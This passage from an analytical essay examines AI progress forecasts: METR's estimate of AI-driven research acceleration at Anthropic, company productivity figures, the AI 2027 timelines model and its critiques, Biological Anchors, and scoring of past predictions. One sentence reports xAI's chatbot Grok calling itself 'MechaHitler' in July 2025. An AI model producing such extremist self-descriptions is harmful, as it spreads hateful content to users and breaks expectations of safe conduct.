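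This interval doesn't cover every choice METR could have made. Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement was therefore looser than its headline interval. It put the rate on well-specified tasks at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but considered 1.3 or 3 times as fast possible.

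Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises further limits that METR listed. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast.

METR is less certain about what caused the speed-up than about its size. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build the models) was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

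Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some independent support. Epoch fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. However, Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These first appeared in late 2024, within METR's comparison period, so Epoch's result supports the claim that AI progress can speed up but not METR's explanation for the latest increase.

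Outsiders can check little of METR's own evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

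METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 because it includes newer models that nobody outside can use. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If Anthropic releases the newer models, other groups can test whether their scores fit the faster line.

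METR was still independent enough to contradict Anthropic, its host. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anyone who read only the public statement would have formed a lower estimate than Anthropic's own staff held.

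### What companies report about themselves

Anthropic publishes other figures that sound more dramatic. As Tom's Hardware reported, the company says that its AI model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges (accepts into its software). It also says that its engineers each merge eight times as much code as they did a few years ago. These figures are unaudited, and Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

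Even if both figures are accurate, neither measures the speed of research. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and AI cuts that time to zero. The same work now takes 60% of a week, so the researcher does about 1.7 times as much, even though AI writes all the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

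In a July post, Thomas Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, since AI can easily write more lines than a job needs. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him, and he noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no human reviewer had.

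Staff surveys are weaker still. When Anthropic reported that Mythos had made its employees four times as productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what employees had been asked and how long they had spent on the answer. In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing its small sample, its coarse questions and the difficulty of judging such effects. By October, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR called these polls very weak evidence.

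| What someone measured at Anthropic | Increase | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Company's own count |
| Productivity with Mythos | 4 times | Staff survey |
| Productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal staff polls |
| Growth rate of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR, from company data |

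These figures are consistent with one another, even though the ones closest to measuring the pace of AI progress are the smallest. A researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for the same computers to finish an experiment, and some of the extra code may not be worth much. But a forecaster who used 12 where the evidence supports about 2 would predict a far faster takeoff.

### Which signals to trust

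Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute high among the signals that forecasters use, and specific arrival dates low. Compute follows the economics of chips and data centres, which change fairly predictably, while a date depends on a definition of AGI and on assumptions about everything that must happen before it arrives. The rating is sensible, but METR's report shows a limit to it. If METR is right that compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, a forecaster who watched only compute could have predicted its supply correctly and still missed the acceleration.

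Before using a measurement in a forecast, a reader should ask who made it, whether anyone else can repeat it, how wide the error is and how far the claim goes beyond the data. For example, Zvi records that in his latest revision, in November, Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. His group named METR's report as the biggest influence on its new forecasts. METR made the measurement using data from Anthropic, and nobody outside can yet repeat it. METR says the true speed-up could be nearer 1.3 or 3. The scores also come from well-specified tasks at one company, while the forecast concerns AI that can do all of a company's research, including deciding which ideas are worth trying.

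## The model that turns measurements into a date

To turn a measurement such as METR's into a date, a forecaster has to assume how fast the measured quantity will grow and what level it must reach. These assumptions often affect the date more than the measurement does.

### The arithmetic of extrapolation

The simplest model needs only three numbers:

$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

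Here $h$ is the present time horizon, $H$ is the horizon at which the forecaster expects the event, $d$ is the doubling time and $T$ is the time until the event. The logarithm is the number of doublings between $h$ and $H$.

Suppose the best AI system has a horizon of 12 hours, and AI will be able to replace a programmer when its horizon reaches one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The target is 167 times the present horizon, which is about 7.4 doublings. In January 2026 METR gave three doubling times, depending on how far back it started the trend.

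| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Wait for a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 years |
| 2019 | 196 days | 4.0 years |

A forecaster who trusts only the recent models therefore expects the event more than two years sooner than one who trusts the whole series.

The date also depends on the target. Lowering the target from three work-years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which moves the date about seven months earlier at 131 days per doubling. Nobody knows the right target, because no AI system has yet replaced a company's programmers.

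The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. This could happen because AI speeds up the research that improves AI. It could also happen because long tasks need few skills beyond those needed for shorter tasks, so that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

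If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, $n$ doublings take

$$T = d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 10d\,(1 - 0.9^n).$$

With a first doubling of four months, 7.4 doublings take about 22 months instead of 30. But $T$ never exceeds $10d$, however large $n$ becomes. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon at 40 months and every finite target before then. Such a curve may still be a good approximation over a short period, but the forecaster needs a reason to believe in its shape.

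### AI 2027's timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model that accompanied *AI 2027*. The model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer can do, but 30 times as fast. The AI must also be efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

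The model has two versions. The time-horizon version extends METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. This version uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of seven months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months for 2024 onward.

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed widely about the target horizon. Lifland thought real coding projects required a horizon of about six months, but raised this to ten work-years because METR's tasks are easier than real ones of the same length. Jurkovic chose six weeks. Both put the probability of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, at 40–45%. They gave constant doubling times a probability of 45–50% and slowing growth 10%.

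Putting their central estimates into the two formulas gives these waits from March 2025:

| | Target | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 20,000 hours | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Jurkovic | 250 hours | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference makes the forecast date more than two years later if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months later if each doubling takes less time than the last.

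The model then makes small adjustments for cost and for unreleased systems inside companies, and a much larger one for AI's help with research. It attributes half of AI progress in 2024 to more computing power and half to better algorithms. In the model, AI speeds up only progress on algorithms, slightly at first and by 8.5 times (Lifland's estimate) or 5.5 times (Jurkovic's) when the superhuman coder arrives. At 8.5 times, overall progress runs at (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times its 2024 rate, so the last stretch before the superhuman coder passes quickly.

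Because the inputs are uncertain, the authors ran the model many times. Each run draws values for most inputs from ranges the authors chose, simulates progress day by day, and records when it reaches the target. The runs produce a spread of dates, and in the time-horizon version both authors' medians fell in 2027.

Lifland put more weight on the other version, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to get from those tasks to real work. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch supplied their own estimates. The table gives the central estimates in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

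| What AI still has to master | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch expected AI to master long tasks sooner than the other two did, but everything else later. Its forecasters wrote in *superhuman coding in ai 2027 not so fast* that their median was November 2033 once they allowed for events outside the model, such as government intervention, a war over Taiwan or trouble at a leading company.

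Lifland's figure for work without automatic feedback shows how such numbers are made. He guessed that removing the feedback would add 1 to 18 months on RE-Bench, multiplied this by 2 to 10 because much real work is harder to judge, and then took 10–50% of the result because AI would already have learned some of the skills. He used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the ranges, and accepted its result of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right. He published all of these steps, so readers can see that the estimate rests on guesses.

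### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The main complaint was that nothing justified the particular superexponential curve.

The authors had argued that METR's trend had recently sped up and that extra length adds less difficulty to long tasks than to short ones. titotal answered that many different curves fit a recent speed-up, and that a year-long project may need years of experience, while an amateur could get through a week-long one with tutorials. The authors had also noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training. titotal showed that this weakens their case, because shrinking delays make progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. He also admitted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative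 less plausible.

titotal then showed how little the starting point matters. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the superexponential curve becomes infinite after 45 months from any starting horizon. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds 36 doublings, or more than 13 years at a constant doubling time. The model's most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland replied that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also give superexponential growth a lower probability at that point. That is a fair answer about nanoseconds. It doesn't explain why an 80-fold disagreement about the target should change the date by less than eight months.

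The most revealing test was to run the model backwards. titotal found that it implied AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic work by 3–30%. titotal blamed an unjustified equation. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in the same part of the code. Let $x$ be the share of the distance to the superhuman coder that AI has covered, and suppose that AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by 1.1 today and by 8.5 at the end. The authors had intended the first formula below, but the code contained the second:

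$$1 + 0.1\left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^x \qquad\qquad 1.1\left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^x$$

Halfway to the target, the intended multiplier is 1.87 and the coded one is 3.06. For past dates, $x$ is negative, so the intended multiplier approaches 1, meaning no help from AI. The coded one falls below 1, which would mean that AI once slowed researchers down. The backward run had therefore shown a symptom of the bug. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the bug shifted the median date by about nine months.

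titotal also objected that the authors had treated two uncertain inputs as exact: the starting horizon of 15 minutes and the 10% reduction in each doubling. Lifland had already given the reduction a range in a revision dated May 2025, which appeared on the website in June, and this moved the median by only one month. Runs with a higher value largely offset runs with a lower one. The central value still matters a great deal. With Lifland's target, a 5% reduction gives a wait of 51 months and a 15% reduction gives 28.

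Other curves fit the past equally well. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they were nearly identical over the existing points. By 2030, one projected an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. METR had only 11 data points, far too few to choose between such curves, let alone to support a model with nine or more inputs. A projection using METR's constant doubling time reached Jurkovic's target in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035.

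In the RE-Bench version, the authors had fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal first called the description of the method false, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in a table. Lifland said he had used the curve as one piece of evidence and adjusted the result by judgement. titotal also complained that the authors had guessed the maximum score instead of estimating it from the data. Lifland had the better argument on this point, because a curve fitted without a set maximum levelled off at about 0.5, while METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0.

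Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the project by saying that too little data existed to forecast AGI without intuition, and that their model was the least bad available. They said that if growth had no superexponential tendency apart from AI's help with research, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would fall significantly but stay above 10%. One commenter replied that the forecast was then evidence of what the forecasters believed rather than evidence of a trend. Another thought readers should treat the model as a check that those beliefs did not contradict known trends.

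The second commenter's reading seems the fairest. Lifland accepted that the model's many adjustable inputs were a reason to distrust it, and that he had probably chosen them, to some extent, to fit his existing views. The model shows that a date around 2027 follows from assumptions that some informed people hold, but it can't show that those assumptions are true.

titotal's points mostly changed how the authors described the model. They removed the argument about release delays, explained that even the "exponential" case speeds up once AI helps with research, and agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical runs. In December they added a disclaimer about intuitive judgement.

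The biggest changes to the numbers in the May revision came from suggestions by another reader, Peter Johnson. The original model had not fully allowed for diminishing returns in research. The revision assumes that each doubling of total research brings the same amount of progress. After 100 years of work in a field, the next step takes another 100 years of work and the one after that takes 200, which offsets part of any increase in research speed. This change alone added 13 months to Lifland's median in the time-horizon version. In total, his median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon version and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps version.

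### The successor model

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new one covers the automation of coding, then of research taste (the skill of choosing which experiments to run), and then a period in which AI does the research itself. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. Lifland's median forecast moved less because it was already later than the old model's.

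Three months later the dates moved earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months instead of 5.5 and a target of one year instead of three.

The simple formula gives a change of similar size. With a starting point of 12 hours, lowering the target moves the date about nine months earlier, and shortening each remaining doubling from 5.5 to 4.25 months moves it another nine. The full model has many more parts, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that about half the change came from a new opinion about what an Automated Coder needs, and the rest from a new estimate of the trend.

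By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways of estimating the date, one using AI companies' revenue and one using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift is $u$ today and must reach $U$, a simplified version of the uplift method gives

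$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right).$$

Subtracting 1 removes the speed programmers would have without AI. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target then takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which the group took as an encouraging sign. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and the rest of the model was the same. Their overall forecasts still differed, with median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until 2070.

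### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This roughly matches a simple calculation. If progress runs at 1.9 times its former rate and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone raises the rate to 1 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.72 times what it was.

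This was far above what their model had predicted. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The new estimate also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Yet in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found measurable quantities progressing at only about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to 75%.

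The group then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by several methods:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
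| Keep only those runs of the existing model that show a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps the model's equations and input ranges but discards every run that conflicts with the new estimate. Few of Kokotajlo's runs can have survived, because the model had given such a large speed-up a probability below 4%. The result therefore depends on combinations of inputs that he had considered unlikely. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, moved the date later because it implied slower growth between May and November.

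The inputs that changed were mainly METR's estimate and newer Anthropic data on automation. The rest of the revision was judgement. The group took METR's central figure largely at face value, even though METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. They looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their forecasts assume that no company or government deliberately slows AI development, so a long pause could delay the event without proving the model wrong.

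Zvi agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, while the group considered it likely. He also thought much of the revision was overdue, since the companies had been describing this acceleration for months.

Tadepalli (2026), who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, raised a more basic objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. The group expects that soon after AI can automate AI research, it will beat experts at almost everything. METR's report is evidence about AI research only. Progress in other fields may depend on collecting data that AI companies don't have, and faster research at Anthropic is no reason for someone who already believed this to change their mind. This objection weakens the group's 35–65% forecast for AI that matches top experts before 2028 much more than its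 forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's records of real research work to measure the length of task AI completes with 80% success. He found that it grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He used little or no Anthropic data, because the company had not published equally detailed figures. His finding and METR's could both be correct if Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, or if benchmark scores were improving faster than performance on messy problems.

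Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, a given amount of extra research brings less and less progress. These are the same diminishing returns that added 13 months to Lifland's median in 2025.

### An earlier model: Biological Anchors

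Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, based its forecast on computing power instead of time horizons. She first estimated how much computation it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She then forecast when someone could afford that computation as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew.

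Since nobody knew the requirement, she used comparisons with biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Other comparisons fell between these, and she gave each a weight. Her median was around 2050.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now pictured a lower bar, since AI that automated AI research might be enough to bring about the rest. She also thought training on short tasks was more likely to suffice, which lowered her estimate of the computation required.

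Later evidence contradicts the model's assumed speed of algorithmic progress more clearly than any of its other inputs. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 16 if it halved every two and a half years, and by a factor of about 33,000 if it halved every eight months. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and progress towards transformative AI may be slower. Even so, the gap is large enough to move a forecast by many years.

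The report's structure has held up better than its date. Because Cotra gave each input separately, a reader can replace the rate of algorithmic progress and keep the rest. Cotra now works at METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, and reports her view that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

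### Testing a model's date

A reader can test a model without knowing the right answer. One way is to change each input in turn and see how far the date moves. The uplift formula from August 2026 is simple enough to do this by hand:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Target uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
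| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | April 2030 |

The 3.5 months comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for an unusually strong model, and 32 is the median target in the full model. The 1.04 is the low end of a METR study of programmers. METR thought the study understated the benefit because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, so the true uplift is probably higher. Still, the table shows that better evidence on present uplift would help more than a better guess about the target.

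Another way is to fit a different curve. If uplift grew linearly at its present rate instead of doubling every five months, it would not reach 20 until 2037. Linear growth fits the surveys poorly, since they suggest several doublings within a year. Still, with the same starting point and target, changing only the shape of the curve moves the date by nine years.

The last test is to remove the assumption that most affects the conclusion. In *AI 2027*'s original model, this was the assumption that AI would help with research before the superhuman coder arrived. For the benchmarks-and-gaps version, titotal found that removing it made Lifland's median date four years later.

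The November 2026 forecasts assume that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but Tadepalli thinks that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If AI accounts for 30% of the increase instead of 80%, its contribution to the speed of progress is 1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 1.3. Zvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so this is at the top of his range. The group's straight-line method could still give a date in 2027, because it assumes only that the recent pace continues. If more computing power for experiments is the cause, that pace will last only as long as Anthropic can keep adding it.

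## Scoring past predictions

Many people who publish forecasts of AGI have also predicted events that should have happened by now. Readers can score those predictions, though nobody can yet compare the AGI forecasts with the outcome.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. For a single yes-or-no question, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36, because the penalty for leaning the wrong way grows with confidence.

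Squaring the gap also rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely, and says so, has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If they say 90% to sound decisive, their expected score worsens to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

A Brier score means little without a baseline, because some questions are much easier than others. Anyone who had given AGI a 1% chance of arriving in each year since 1960 would have scored 0.0001 almost every time without knowing anything about computers. The remedy is to score a simple rule on the same questions and compare:

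$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's score}}{\text{rule's score}}$$

A forecaster who scores 0.10 when the rule scores 0.20 has a skill of 0.5. If the rule instead scores 0.08, the skill is negative, and readers would have done better to follow the rule.

For AI capabilities, the obvious rule is to extend the recent trend, and it can be hard to beat. Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch's correction of the problems in June may explain some of the later rise, but the score had already passed his forecast by then.

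Todd says he often set his forecasts halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. Extending the fast trend would have been more accurate. But choosing that trend would have taken some judgement, because in early 2025 it was unclear which of the two would continue. For that reason, a fair baseline is one that someone wrote down before the results came in.

### How *AI 2027* has done

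When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in early 2026, it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had leading AI companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation was at that level in October, six months after publication. A simple version of the calculation divides two months by six, which gives about a third of the predicted pace.

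Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 quantitative predictions, grouped them into categories and averaged the categories. They found that progress had run at 58–66% of the predicted pace, depending on the kind of average. They then applied a pace of 65% to the scenario's takeoff, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They thought even this was slightly early, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

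The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, against a prediction of 18 billion. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The prediction was also slightly above the ceiling of about 84% that the benchmark's faulty tests imply. Respondents to *AI 2025*, a survey by the website AI Digest, also overestimated progress on the benchmark, forecasting 88% for the end of the year when the actual score was 81%.

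Lifland and Kokotajlo published their predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they chose a harsher summary because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they consider less informative about timelines than capabilities are. This choice is reasonable, but it shows how much freedom a grader has. At 84%, the takeoff would begin in spring 2027 instead of late 2027.

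The forecasters' treatment of time horizons raises a bigger problem. The graph they shared with the public in 2025 contained an error. The 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of their model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. Correcting their own mistake therefore turned a clear miss into a success. They reported both numbers, but an outside grader would probably have used the graph that readers saw.

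Coding uplift was the weakest category, with a grade of 17%. Forecasters who grade such a prediction are comparing two of their own guesses. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was about where the scenario had started. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a critic complained that the 65% relied heavily on benchmarks and data centres. One of the scenario's authors explained there that the low coding grade mostly reflected their lower estimate of the starting level, rather than slow growth since.

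Some of the qualitative verdicts also depended on how generous the graders were. In the scenario, AI systems in public use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo listed this as a possible counterexample but did not decide whether it counted, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked. They also reported that the leading American company was 0–2 months ahead of its rivals, rather than the predicted 3–9. A reader asked which company they meant, and how anyone could grade the claim without knowing.

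In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the grade, adding a note that put the pace at "more like 75%", which would start the takeoff in about August 2027. By Todd's account, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November the group reported that AI's help with research was five months ahead of schedule, about nine months after it had been the worst category. Real acceleration may explain much of this change, but so may poor measurement, since every measure of AI's help with research is poor.

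Outside gradings are less independent than they look. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts and says events have moved at 70–90% of its predicted pace, but that range comes from the AI Futures Project's own update of August 2026. A separate review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. It described the delay as "weeks, not months", and acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify. But the scenario was only five months old at the end of August, so a one-month delay means events moved at about 83% of the predicted pace.

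Naam used a different measure and reached a much harsher verdict. From records of real work inside the companies, he put the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The task lengths in *AI 2027*'s forecast were more than 100 times as long. However, *AI 2027* used METR's scale and warned that real work could be much harder than METR's tasks. Naam's comparison is therefore stronger evidence against reading the curve as a description of office work than against the forecast itself. It still matters for the scenario's plot, which requires AI to do real research.

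### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Much of Kokotajlo's reputation comes from an earlier essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", published on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025 that someone who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay appeared.

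Alexander's judgement is informed but not neutral, since he made it while introducing *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote with Kokotajlo. It is also a judgement of the overall impression. Kokotajlo's earlier essay gives no probabilities for its events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and it predicted some developments too late and overestimated others. Kokotajlo predicted that AI would match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to become a major force. Second Thoughts notes that one of *AI 2027*'s authors has since acknowledged that such propaganda has been less effective than feared.

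Deciding what to compare the essay with is harder. Most people in 2021 would have found it far-fetched, and it was clearly more accurate than their expectations. But if most of the small group already following language models closely would have found it unsurprising, the essay is better evidence for that group's shared view than for Kokotajlo's personal skill. Few of them wrote down their expectations in similar detail, which makes the comparison difficult, but Kokotajlo deserves credit for doing so.

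### Executives and sceptics

In March 2025 Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90% of the code", and that in 12 months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. The deadline for the first prediction fell between June and September 2025. No outcome could have proved the second prediction wrong, because he said only that it may happen.

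People disagreed about whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took it to be all the code anyone produced, which is the natural reading of the words. On that reading, the prediction failed. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F, though a chatbot cannot measure the world's code.

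In October 2025 several articles reported that Amodei had said AI now wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, and the prediction began to look like a claim about his own company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) accepted that narrower meaning for the sake of argument and still doubted that the prediction had come true. Anthropic's mid-2026 figure of more than 80% supports this doubt, since the company would probably have said if the share had passed 90%.

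The direction was right, however. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited Amodei's prediction exactly a year later. The blogger had saved it expecting to laugh, but concluded, from impression rather than measurement, that AI probably was generating 90% or more of new lines of code by then. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that what the leaders of AI companies expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18. A reader who had applied this to Amodei's prediction would have expected AI to reach 90% between September 2025 and September 2026, which is a more useful forecast than either the original or a flat dismissal of it.

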